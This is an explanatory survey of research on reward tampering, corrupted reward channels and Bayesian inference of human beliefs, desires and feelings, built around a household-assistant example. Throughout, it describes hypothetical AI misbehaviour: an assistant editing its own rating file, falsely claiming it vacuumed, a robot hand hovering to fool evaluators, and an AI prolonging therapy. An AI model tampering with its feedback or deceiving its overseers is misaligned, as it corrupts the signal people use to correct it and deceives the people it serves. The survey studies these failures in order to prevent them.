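Assistance games, a family of models in AI research, have this structure. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop them, described them on the podcast AXRP (2021). A person and an AI system both pursue the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the system has to learn about it through their interactions.

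The change affects what the assistant calculates after an edit. Suppose it has skipped the bedroom and, knowing about the allergy, puts the odds that Ana is comfortable at 1 to 4. If nobody has touched the file, a 9 is good evidence that she is comfortable. It might have a probability of 0.9 if she is comfortable and 0.1 if she isn't, which would raise the odds ninefold, to 9 to 4. If the assistant wrote the 9 itself, the 9 carries no information about Ana, even though it favoured the file explanation by 99 to 1. The file would hold a 9 whether or not she is comfortable, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4.

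To get this right, the assistant needs to know that how Ana feels affects the file and not the reverse, so writing in the file won't clear her nose. It also has to know that its own entry replaces the one copied from the screen. And it has to recognise less direct ways of doing the same thing, such as asking a repairman to "fix" the copying program. An assistant that had noticed only that 9s and comfort go together would write a 9 and conclude that Ana felt better.

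It's hard to see how the assistant could learn all of this from its rewards. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that treat the intended reward as a hidden quantity and the user's feedback as data about it, a design they call direct learning. Such an agent needs a likelihood, which is a rule for how probable each piece of feedback is given what the user wants and what the agent has done. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't check this rule against data, and the designer has to supply the rule. One existing suggestion is to assume that people pursue what they want more or less rationally. That assumption gives a likelihood for the ratings Ana really gave, but not for a 9 that came from somewhere else.

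Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's only motive for influencing the feedback is to make it more informative, provided that the likelihood is correct and that the feedback has no side effects on the world or the reward and reveals nothing except what the user wants. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. A faulty program at first rewards the agent for collecting rocks, but the agent can get the program corrected by visiting the user. A direct learner that trusts the user visits the user at once and then collects diamonds, whereas an ordinary reward-maximiser changes the settings so that it is rewarded for both rocks and diamonds.

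An agent that wants better information may seek it in harmful ways, and Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcefully interrogates its user. A mistaken likelihood can be dangerous in a less obvious way. If the assistant wrongly believed that Ana rates carelessly when she is tired, it would ignore a sincere 2 given late at night. Everitt and colleagues also describe a design that needs no hand-written likelihood. The agent predicts what feedback it would have received had it followed some harmless fixed policy, and pursues the goal that feedback indicates. Ana's assistant might predict what she would have wanted if it had only stood in the hall and listened. It could then miss that she changed her mind because of something it actually did.

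### Value reinforcement learning

In 2016, Everitt and Hutter tried to get the benefits of this approach without asking the designer to describe every way of tampering. Their value reinforcement learning starts from the equation introduced earlier, *r* = *d*ₛ(*u\**(*s*)), where *d*ₛ is the channel's effect on the principal's inner reward. They call *d*ₛ the self-delusion function.

The agent takes one action, ends up in one state and receives one reward. It keeps two sets of beliefs. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the reward *r* will arrive in state *s*, and *C*(*u*) is the probability that *u* is the principal's true utility function. In Ana's house, *B* is about the file and *C* is about Ana. The agent values an action *a* by averaging over what might happen and what it would then believe:

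*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) *B*(*r* | *s*) *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) *u*(*s*).

This formula treats the reward as evidence about *u*, but it doesn't help on its own, because the agent takes every observed reward at face value. Everitt and Hutter show this with a chess program that could lose on purpose, and the same numbers apply to Ana. Suppose rewards can be −1, 0 or 1. The assistant thinks there is a two-thirds chance that Ana wants the bedroom vacuumed, in which case skipping it is worth −1, and a one-third chance that she wants it left alone, in which case skipping it is worth 1. Dusting the shelves is worth 0 either way.

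Skipping the bedroom without tampering with the file has an expected value of −1/3, so the assistant should dust the shelves. But suppose it skips the bedroom and writes a 1 into the file. An unvacuumed bedroom earns a 1 only if Ana wants it left alone, so the assistant treats the 1 it wrote as evidence and becomes certain that she does. Skipping is now worth 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that this pattern is general. Among the utility functions that fit a reward *r*, the average value of the state is always exactly *r*, so the agent chooses the same actions as one that maximises reward.

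They therefore restrict the agent to "consistency preserving" actions. An action qualifies if, in every state it could lead to, *B*(*r* | *s*) equals *C*(*r* | *s*) for every reward *r*, where *C*(*r* | *s*) is the total probability of the utility functions that assign state *s* the value *r*. Skipping the bedroom without editing the file qualifies, because *B* and *C* both assign probability one third to a reward of 1. If the assistant also edits the file, *B* makes a reward of 1 certain while *C* still gives it one third, so the rule excludes the edit without anyone having to tell the assistant that writing to the file is tampering.

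For a permitted action, *B*(*r* | *s*) cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule:

Σᵣ *B*(*r* | *s*) × *C*(*u*) *C*(*r* | *s*, *u*) / *C*(*r* | *s*) = Σᵣ *C*(*u*) *C*(*r* | *s*, *u*) = *C*(*u*).

The beliefs that the agent expects to have afterwards are, on average, the ones it has already. The value of an action shrinks to

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) *C*(*u*) *u*(*s*),

and the observed reward has dropped out, so the agent has no reason to tamper with it. It can still learn, because the reward that actually arrives changes its beliefs. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

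The proof requires that *B* and *C* agree in every state where the channel is healthy and that at least one action is permitted. Everitt and Hutter further assume that the channel stays healthy unless the agent deliberately corrupts it, to conclude that the agent also learns the right utility function. That assumption is doubtful in a house with a buggy copying program. They leave open the extension to long sequences of actions.

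They tested the idea on a toy problem with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four channel conditions. The channel could be healthy, reverse the sign of every reward, always give −3 or always give 3. An ordinary reward-maximiser always went to a state where the reading was stuck at 3. The restricted agent worked out *C* from two states that it knew to be healthy, and under most settings its permitted actions led only to healthy states. Those two trusted states were essential. For Ana, they might be a few days when an engineer made sure that her rating reached the file intact.

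### Gaps in the restriction

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) found that an agent can manipulate a learning process even if its actions can't change what it expects, on average, to conclude about its goal. They call such a process "unriggable". In one example, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and it is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process counts as unriggable, but the agent now gets its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

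Everitt and Hutter's restriction seems to have a similar gap, though neither paper mentions the similarity. If the assistant thought it equally likely that Ana wanted the bedroom vacuumed or left alone, a gadget that reversed her ratings would pass the check, since a 1 and a −1 would still have a probability of one half each. The assistant would have no particular reason to install the gadget, but if it were installed, the assistant would learn the opposite of what she wanted.

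Armstrong and colleagues prefer a stronger condition, "uninfluenceable", under which the right goal is a fact about the world that the agent can discover but not influence. They imagine a child who will take up whatever career a parent recommends. If the child knows that its mother would say banker and its father doctor, it can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. If both parents would give the same answer, the child learns that answer whichever parent it asks.

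A more important gap for a theory-of-mind prior is that the candidates for *u* can include a function on which the principal just wants a high observed reward. In Ana's house, this would be the hypothesis that she wants a high number in the file, which fits every possible reward, edited or not. It is a version of the conclusion that Cohen and colleagues said no observation could refute. Everitt and Hutter say that such functions may be harmless if their prior probability is low enough. They also sketch a class of utility functions that add up the same local score over every part of the world, so that a small part like the file could contribute only a little.

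A prior that favoured utility functions about Ana over utility functions about the file would supply that low probability. It would also hold up better than the odds of 1000 to 1 did, although this is an inference from the theorem. Editing the file remains forbidden unless the assistant is already certain that Ana wants it, and no permitted action can shift the assistant's expected beliefs. The assistant therefore can't bring its odds down to 1 to 10 by running experiments, but an accident could still lower them. If the copying program produced a 9 after a day of sneezing and the assistant took it at face value, the hypothesis that Ana cares about the file would become more probable, just as the file explanation did before.

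### Checking one source against another

In the remaining case, the number is wrong and the assistant doesn't know it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, with the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, giving the maximum reading. They measure an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the truth from the start.

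Their first result is that without some assumption about the corruption, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. For any world there is a mirror image in which a state truly worth *r* is worth 1 − *r*, and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards are the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. The robot may suspect that the shower reading is false, but it cannot rule out that the shower reading is true and the reward for baking cakes is false.

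Assuming that corruption is rare helps less than one might hope. Everitt and colleagues construct a class of worlds in which at most two states are corrupt, high rewards are plentiful and the agent can go wherever it likes. An agent that treats observed rewards as evidence about the true reward can still do as badly as one that simply maximises the observed reward. With 100 risky states, both can lose 99 per cent of the available reward. The evidence-based agent comes to favour the observed reward that seems the best sign of a good state, and in the worst case the corrupt state is the one that produces it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that using reward as evidence is "no magic bullet". It lets an agent ignore a reward it knows it has corrupted, but not one that is corrupt without its knowledge.

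Data about a state collected from other states can solve this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the value of standing in the shower only while it stands there, which is where its sensor fails. If it can also learn about the shower from the kitchen, by asking somebody, it can check the false reading against another source. Suppose at most *q* states are corrupt (a different *q* from the one in the testing threshold). Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent able to reach every state can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time, if it can observe the value of each state either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different places. In the second case, most of the observations must be correct, so the agent can rely on a majority vote. Under these conditions the evidence-based agent's average regret falls to zero.

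Everitt and colleagues then consider which kinds of data meet the conditions. Stories do fairly well, because an agent can hear a story about a shower almost anywhere. So do careful human evaluations that the agent receives back in the laboratory. Watching a person act is a borderline case, because the person's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states, and the agent may misperceive those actions exactly where its senses fail. They expect a combination of sources to be safest, and observe that people learn what to value from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements.

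Ana's assistant could compare a 9 in the file with the sound of her sneezing, the number of tissues in the bin and what she said last week about dusty rooms. If most of these conflict with the 9, it should doubt the file. A bias toward explanations that involve Ana would help the assistant treat all of these as evidence about the same question, whereas under the file hypothesis the tissues are irrelevant. The comparison is reliable only if the limit on corruption holds, though, and an assistant that could alter all of its own senses could break that limit. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent's own actions can change the corruption.

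When there is nothing to compare the reward with, they suggest quantilisation, which means choosing at random among the options that look good instead of taking the one that looks best. In a small grid, four squares had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. A standard learning algorithm settled on the corrupt square, with an average observed reward of 0.92 and an average true reward of 0.009. The best randomising agent had about the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77. The method needs no theory of where reward comes from, but it works only if good options far outnumber corrupt ones.

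These theorems concern faulty senses, and Everitt and colleagues say that mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. For example, if the assistant falsely tells Ana that it has vacuumed, her rating, her thanks and her cheerful report to a friend on the phone will agree because they all come from the same false belief. A majority vote among them would wrongly indicate that the room is clean, and the sneezing would be the only evidence against it.

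## Inferring what another person feels, believes and wants

To notice that Ana's rating rests on a false belief, the assistant needs a model of how her beliefs, wants and feelings produce what she does. Cognitive scientists have built models like this for simple actions, such as walking to one place rather than another, and other researchers have begun to extend them to ratings and emotions.

### Running a plan backwards

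Bayesian theory of mind is a family of models that infer mental states by asking which beliefs and desires would make the observed behaviour likely. The modeller starts by assuming that the person plans. She has beliefs *b* about the world and desires *d*, and she tends to choose the action that she expects to serve her desires best. The model then computes how probable her action *a* would be under each combination of beliefs and desires, and Bayes' rule turns these figures around:

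*P*(*b*, *d* | *a*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *b*, *d*) × *P*(*b*, *d*).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the products still have to be divided by their total. The planner predicts actions from mental states. Researchers call the reverse calculation, which infers mental states from actions, inverse planning.

Suppose Ana spends a night on the sofa. Before seeing this, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.3 to her believing that the bedroom is dusty and 0.5 to her minding dust. In its model of her planning, the bed is worth 2.2 points more than the sofa, but dust lowers the bed's value by 4.4 points if she minds it. The sofa is therefore the better choice only if she minds dust and believes that the bedroom is dusty. People don't always pick the better option, so modellers often assume "noisy rationality", which makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value.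 An advantage of 2.2 points then gives the better option a probability of 0.9.

| Ana's belief and desire | Prior | Probability of the sofa | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it is dusty, minds dust | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.61 |
| Believes it is dusty, doesn't mind | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.07 |
| Believes it is clean, minds dust | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.16 |
| Believes it is clean, doesn't mind | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.16 |

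After one night, the probability that she believes the room is dusty has risen from 0.3 to 0.68, and the probability that she minds dust from 0.5 to 0.77. The two conclusions depend on each other. If the assistant later learned that she had thought the room was clean, the probability that she minds dust would fall back to 0.5, because dust could no longer explain her night on the sofa.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) tested whether people reason like this. Participants watched animations of a hungry student walking around a campus where food trucks parked in two places, one hidden behind a building. In some animations, the student walked past the first truck, looked around the corner, and turned back. Most of us would conclude that the student was hoping for a truck that wasn't there. Participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected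 to find out of sight. The Bayesian model's ratings closely matched theirs, slightly more so for desires than for beliefs. Three simpler models did worse overall. One assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, another left out the effort of walking, and the third used features of the movement but left out planning. In a second experiment, participants couldn't see where the food carts were and worked it out from a student's path. Ana's assistant might likewise learn that a room is dusty from the way she avoids it.

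Infants seem to make a simple version of the inference before they can walk. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) assume that an agent maximises a utility *U* = *R* − *C*, the reward of reaching a goal minus the cost of getting there. They showed 80 infants cartoons in which a circle jumped a low barrier to reach a square but refused to jump a medium one. To reach a triangle, the circle jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. If the circle maximises *R* − *C*, the triangle must be worth more to it than the cost of a medium jump, and the square less. The circle reached each target equally often, so counting successes would not reveal this difference in value.

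The infants then saw the circle standing between the two targets on level ground. They looked for an average of 27.0 seconds when it chose the square and 21.6 seconds when it chose the triangle. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise. The difference appeared in all three experiments, which used barriers, ramps and gaps in the floor respectively, so no single feature such as height or path length explains it. Liu and colleagues also compared computer models of the infants' expectations, and only a model with general variables for both cost and reward fitted these results and earlier ones. They don't know whether infants think of the cost as felt effort or physical work, or whether infants would count other costs, such as risk.

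Effort could be useful evidence of what Ana wants in her house, though nobody in these studies rated anything. Entering a 9 takes her no more effort than entering a 2. If she carries the vacuum upstairs herself despite a bad back, that shows how much she wants a clean bedroom better than a rating could.

A food-truck model needs only a short list of possible beliefs, but Ana could believe almost anything about her house. *AutoToM* (2025) has a language model propose candidate beliefs, which a Bayesian model then weighs. Its prompt specifies that the beliefs should be relevant to the story, whether or not they are likely, and should exclude emotional attitudes. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) works with beliefs expressed in ordinary language and studies which of them people choose to mention when they explain an action. It uses a model of planning, which is also a causal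 model, so one can change a belief in it and see whether the action changes. The assistant would use the same method to check whether Ana's 9 depended on what it had told her.

### What a rating is evidence of

Giving a rating is also an action, so the same method should apply to it, but more steps lead from a clean room to a rating of 9 than from hunger to a food truck. This report infers the following steps from these models, not from a published account. Ana forms a belief about what happened, such as that the assistant vacuumed. She then judges the work based on that belief and on what she feels and wants. She may give a higher score than her judgement supports out of politeness, perhaps because her nephew installed the assistant.

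Any of these can change without the others. Ana might sneeze all night, blame the pollen, and still think the vacuuming was excellent. Or her nose might clear because the pollen season ended, and she might credit the assistant.

Suppose she gives a 9 with probability 0.8 if she believes the room is clean. If she believes it is dusty, she gives a 9 with probability 0.05 when she is being blunt and 0.4 when she is being polite. When she inspects the room herself, she concludes that it is clean with probability 0.95 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. When she relies on the assistant's word, she believes the room is clean with probability 0.95 whether or not it is.

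| How Ana arrives at her rating | Chance of a 9 if the room is clean | Chance of a 9 if it is dusty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| She inspects the room and is blunt | 0.76 | 0.13 | 6.1 |
| She inspects the room and is polite | 0.78 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| She relies on the assistant's word and is blunt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 |

The same 9 can therefore multiply the odds of a clean room by six, by less than two, or by one. Sneezing doesn't depend on her beliefs or manners. If she is eight times as likely to sneeze in a dusty room as in a clean one, a night of sneezing divides the odds of a clean room by eight in all three cases, which slightly outweighs even a blunt 9 given after an inspection.

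### Crediting the rating to what Ana thinks happened

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out how to learn from someone whose beliefs are mistaken. They begin with an early experiment in which engineers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators, watching on video, sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it. Ordinary training attributes their approval to what the hand actually did, so the hand learns to hover in front of the ball. Lang and Forré propose attributing the approval to what the evaluator believed had happened. If an evaluator approved because she thought she saw a grasp, the system should learn that she likes grasping.

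They describe events by features, which are properties the person cares about. Each feature *i* has a value *Rᵢ* to her. If *λᵢ* is how strongly the feature is really present and *εᵢ* is how strongly she believes it to be present, then

her feedback = Σ *εᵢ* *Rᵢ*,

true value to her = Σ *λᵢ* *Rᵢ*.

The same *Rᵢ* appear in both lines, so the system can use Ana's beliefs to work out the *Rᵢ* from her feedback, then use those *Rᵢ* to score what really happened. When Ana gives a 9 to vacuuming that never took place, the assistant would learn that she values a vacuumed bedroom and would score its own behaviour that day as a failure.

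Lang and Forré illustrate the calculation with a child called Alice, who scores four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 give two equations with two unknowns. Their only solution is that non-linear storytelling is worth 2 to Alice and moral lessons are worth −1. Story 3 then gives a value of 1 for scariness, and story 1 gives −2 for rule-breaking. The scores for these four stories are enough to predict how much she would like any other story whose features are known.

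The method fails if some change to the *Rᵢ* would leave every piece of feedback the same but alter the value of something that could really happen. Lang and Forré call the set of such changes in value the ambiguity, and a model of the person's beliefs complete if there is no ambiguity. A model is complete if the features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the person has, at some point, believed she was looking at. This condition requires her to notice every kind of problem that can occur at least some of the time, though not every time.

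Their example is a person who reviews computer code and misses a security flaw. If she never notices a flaw in any of the code she sees, her feedback is consistent with any value she might place on flaws, and the system could even conclude that she likes them. If she notices a flaw in just one other piece of code, the ambiguity disappears, although she still misses the first one. Similarly, Ana's ratings can't show how much she minds dust under the bed until she has found some there, or at least believed she had.

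Knowledge about the person can stand in for missing feedback. Without story 3, Alice's scores don't determine the value of scariness. But if we already know that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, three stories are enough. Lang and Forré also analyse a small grid where a hand has to press a button and the evaluator watches from below, so she can't always tell which of two mirror-image positions she is looking at. A reward of 1 in one position and −1 in the other would cancel out in everything she sees. The problem disappears if we assume that she doesn't care which way round the scene is. In both cases, a prior about what people want resolves an ambiguity that more ratings of the same kind couldn't. This supports the idea behind a theory-of-mind prior, although these priors concern what the person values, not whether the reward is about a person at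 all.

Nobody can write down everything Ana cares about. Lang and Forré show that a substitute model is enough if it "covers" the true model, meaning it can express every combination of values and feedback that the true model can. If the substitute is also complete, any set of values that reproduces her feedback assigns the correct value to every possible outcome.

They suggest building the substitute from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data, and using its internal activations as the features. One copy of the network would receive only what Ana saw and would ideally have the same blind spots. Engineers would fit a weighted sum of that copy's activations to her ratings. They would then apply the same weights to the activations of a second copy, which receives everything that happened, including the vacuum's motor log, and use the result as the reward.

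Giving the first copy Ana's blind spots is, as they acknowledge, the most speculative part. They offer three ways to do it:

- Stick to tasks where Ana lacks information and not skill, so that hiding the same information from the network is enough.
- Prompt the network to "think about the following input like a typical human evaluator", or train it further to do so.
- Use an earlier and less capable version of the same network.

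The prompt might change only the network's answers. Other researchers have found that a network's activations can sometimes reveal that a statement is false even when the network answers that it is true, so the first copy might still represent a flaw that Ana missed. The proposal also requires the things people care about to correspond to weighted sums of activations. Research on interpreting neural networks gives some support for this, but Lang and Forré ran no experiment. Their first suggestion is the easiest to adopt. It is ordinary training from human feedback, except that the network learning to predict Ana's ratings is given only what she saw.

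Their equations also treat feedback as an honest report of what the person believes. They have no term for politeness, so if Ana always added two points out of kindness to her nephew, the assistant would attribute those points to whatever she thought it had done.

People's feedback also depends on what they think the learner has understood. Ana might stop giving low scores for dusty shelves because she assumes the assistant knows about the shelves by now. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built a learner that tracks its teacher's possibly mistaken beliefs about what it knows. Participants taught it a rule for sorting cards by colour, fill, number or shape. When the learner estimated that a teacher had misjudged its progress, it told them, for example by saying that they seemed to be teaching it about shape but the rule could still be about fill.

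Callaghan and colleagues analysed data from 30 people, each of whom taught this learner and two simpler ones. After these corrections, people chose more informative cards than they did after comparable two-part comments from the simpler learners. They also rated this learner's feedback as more useful, averaging 3.62 against 3.14 for each of the others. They didn't finish faster or feel more confident, and many couldn't tell the learners apart. The task had only a few possible rules, so we don't yet know whether the approach would help in a house.

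### Inferring feelings

Under the experience explanation, the assistant has to infer emotions as well as beliefs and desires. Most computational models for inferring emotions draw on appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion results from how a person evaluates an event against what they wanted and expected.

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) combines this theory with inverse planning. It uses a television game in which two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of up to $100,000. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The model first infers a player's beliefs and preferences from the choice to split or steal. It then compares the outcome with what the player expected and wanted, and with what might have happened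 instead. Finally, it uses a mapping learned from people's answers to turn these comparisons into predictions for 20 emotions, including joy, relief, guilt and envy.

The model reproduced the emotions that online participants predicted for the players. A version in which players cared only about money did not, and almost every emotion also required preferences about fairness or reputation. The reputation term is the closest thing in these models to politeness, since it covers people who act partly because of how they will look to others. An earlier model of lottery players used only three quantities: the amount won, the difference between the amount won and the amount expected, and the absolute size of that difference. It captured observers' predictions for eight emotions, but it predicted the same feelings for every player who won the same prize.

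Emotions can also serve as evidence. If Ana opens the bedroom door and looks pleased and surprised, she probably wanted a clean room and didn't expect one. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, a review, writes this "reverse appraisal" with the same rule as before, where *e* is the emotion and *o* the outcome:

*P*(*b*, *d* | *e*, *o*) ∝ *P*(*e* | *b*, *d*, *o*) × *P*(*b*, *d*).

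Language models could already infer much of what a person feels, believes and wants in 2024. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024) tested three models on short scenarios with a missing element, such as what had happened or how the person appraised it. Given the person's emotions and appraisals, the models agreed with people 79 per cent of the time on what had happened. On whether an event served the person's goals, GPT-4 agreed with participants 89 per cent of the time, slightly more than participants agreed with each other (86 per cent). The models did worse at inferring whether the person felt safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 61 per cent, while participants agreed with each other 70 per cent of the time.

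These tests measure agreement with observers, who can be wrong about what somebody feels. Houlihan and colleagues say they are modelling people's intuitive theory of emotion, not testing whether it is accurate. They mention one result based on people's own reports. Given human ratings of 25 appraisal variables, a classifier picked the emotion that people said they had felt, out of 14 choices, for 51 per cent of 6,000 real events. Random guessing would have been right about 7 per cent of the time, so the appraisals are informative, but the classifier was still wrong about almost half of the events.

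Appraisal theory also fits some emotions better than others. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared people's average appraisals with the patterns found in an earlier meta-analysis. The correlation exceeded 0.75 for eight of twelve emotions but was not statistically significant for guilt, surprise, pride and boredom. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) adds that a person can feel several emotions at once, which makes them harder to infer. For example, Ana may be relieved that the room is clean and annoyed that the vacuum woke her.

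An assistant can therefore make a reasonable guess about Ana's feelings, but it has no record of them to correct the guess against. It would guess better from a physical sign such as sneezing, which is closely tied to the feeling that matters most here. For boredom or hurt pride, it would mostly rely on what people in general would expect her to feel.

### Confusing means with ends

Ana's choices also depend on what she expects to happen next. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case a helpful assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream. Philosophers would call health a terminal goal in the second case, because she wants it for itself,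 and eating vegetables an instrumental goal, because she wants it for what it leads to.

Common methods of learning from human choices don't separate what a person wants from what she believes. They show her two short clips of behaviour and assume that she picks the one containing more reward. Marklund and colleagues assume instead that she also counts the reward she expects after the clip ends. They prove that the learned reward then equals the value of each situation plus a constant, rather than the true reward, if each comparison covers a single step from the same starting point and there are enough comparisons to link all the situations. The value of a situation is the future reward expected from it. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

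Although such a mixture gives the assistant credit for making progress, Marklund and colleagues show that it can be disastrous. Their example has three situations and fits Ana's house quite well. On an ordinary day, nothing much happens and the reward is 0. While the vacuum is running, her reward is −1 per step because of the noise. The first breath in a freshly cleaned room gives a reward of 100. After that, it takes 100 steps on average before the room is dirty enough to vacuum again. Vacuuming when needed yields about 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step.

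Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 points per step to a running vacuum, because Ana's choices showed that she welcomed the sound. Under this reward, vacuuming when needed earns about 1.03 per step, while leaving the vacuum on constantly earns 5. The assistant therefore vacuums all night, and Ana gets −1 per step, the worst average possible. The proof covers any fixed amount of confusion, however slight, as long as the final goal is valuable enough and rare enough.

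The theorem applies only to this example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever people can enjoy the real goal only occasionally and the assistant can repeat an unpleasant step toward it. They point to an agent trained from human feedback on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which had to climb a ladder to reach a key but stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that has learned to value short periods in which a patient resists washing their hands. It might keep asking for short periods indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming.

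Unlike the people watching the robot hand, who were wrong about what had happened, Ana may be right about both what happened and what will follow. The assistant's mistake is to ignore that she was thinking about what would follow. It needs to model her beliefs about the future as well as the past, and a bias toward explaining reward by her mental states would at least direct its attention to those beliefs. But an assistant with this bias would still vacuum all night if it took her choices to reflect her enjoyment of the moment, which is also a mental state.

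### Why the simplest reading of a person can be wrong

Every inference so far has relied on an assumption about how Ana's wants lead to her actions. In the sofa example, the assumption was noisy rationality, which allows random mistakes but not systematic ones. If Ana forgot her allergy pills every evening, someone using this assumption would gradually conclude that she didn't want to take them.

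Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an assistant can't learn a person's wants and her habits of reasoning together by preferring the simplest account that fits. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. A pair is compatible with her if *p*(*R*) equals what she does. Even perfect knowledge of her behaviour rules out no *R*, because for any *R* some planner produces that behaviour.

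Among the compatible pairs are several that nobody would take seriously:

- Ana wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour whatever she wants.
- Ana is perfectly rational, and wants to do exactly what she does at each moment.
- Ana is perfectly irrational, and always does what she least wants to do.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A few extra instructions are enough to compute Ana's behaviour from any compatible pair, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A few instructions are also enough to build each of the absurd pairs from her behaviour, so these are about as simple as a pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account has to be longer because it must include detailed information about her biases. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the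 last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that a sensible account has to be longer is a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on using a reasonable programming language.

Reversing both everything Ana wants and her planner gives an account that fits the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple as the sensible account. In the reversed account, Ana loves dust but is hopeless at getting it. She is making a mistake whenever she asks for a clean room, gives one a 9 or sleeps on the sofa when the bedroom is dusty.

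A theory-of-mind prior doesn't exclude this account, because the account explains every reward by Ana's mental states and not by a screen or a file. An assistant that accepted it would leave the file alone and fill the bedroom with dust for her sake. To rule it out, the designers would have to build in beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Two examples are "people usually get some of what they are trying to get" and "struggling to breathe is bad for people". Observation can't supply these assumptions, because every compatible pair predicts the same observations. Since people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions without having learned them by watching one another.

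## How infants and formal tests tell an agent from an object

Inverse planning assumes that there is an agent who plans. If Ana's assistant treated her as just another moving object, like a curtain in a draught, it would not attribute beliefs or wants to her, and it would never consider explaining its reward by her feelings. The assistant therefore needs a way to tell agents from other objects. Infants can do this before their first birthday, and psychologists have identified several of the cues they use. AI researchers have also written formal definitions of an agent that a program could apply.

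### Reaching, and taking the short way

Most experiments on these cues treat a longer look as a sign of surprise. Psychologists usually show an infant the same event until the infant loses interest, then change something.

Woodward used this method in 1998 to study reaching. A person repeatedly reached for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. The experimenter then swapped the toys, and the person reached either for the bear in its new place or for the ball in the bear's old place. As Woo (2023) recounts in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, infants of 6 and 9 months looked longer when the person reached for the ball. They had linked the reach to the toy more than to the place. Nine-month-olds didn't show this pattern when an arm-sized object touched the toy, and six-month-olds didn't when a lifeless object with finger-like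 parts grasped it.

Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, points out that this result may only show that the infants associated a hand with a toy, without thinking that the hand moved to get it. A better test changes the surroundings so that the same movement no longer serves any purpose.

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) showed twelve-month-olds a cartoon in which a small circle jumped over an obstacle to reach a large circle. They then removed the obstacle. In one test event the small circle jumped anyway, and in the other it went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, though they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path. For a second group, the obstacle had stood behind the small circle from the start, so the jump had never served any purpose.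 These infants looked equally long at both events.

Csibra reports the same result at nine months, and Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues reproduced the basic effect in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025). They showed 24 twelve-month-olds a yellow circle moving toward a strawberry. The infants looked for an average of 17.3 seconds when the circle took a needless detour and 10.0 seconds when it went straight there. These looking times were about 324 times as probable if infants expect efficient movement as if they don't. The infants in the earlier study of effort, who judged what a circle wanted by the barriers it would jump, must also have treated a plain shape as an agent.

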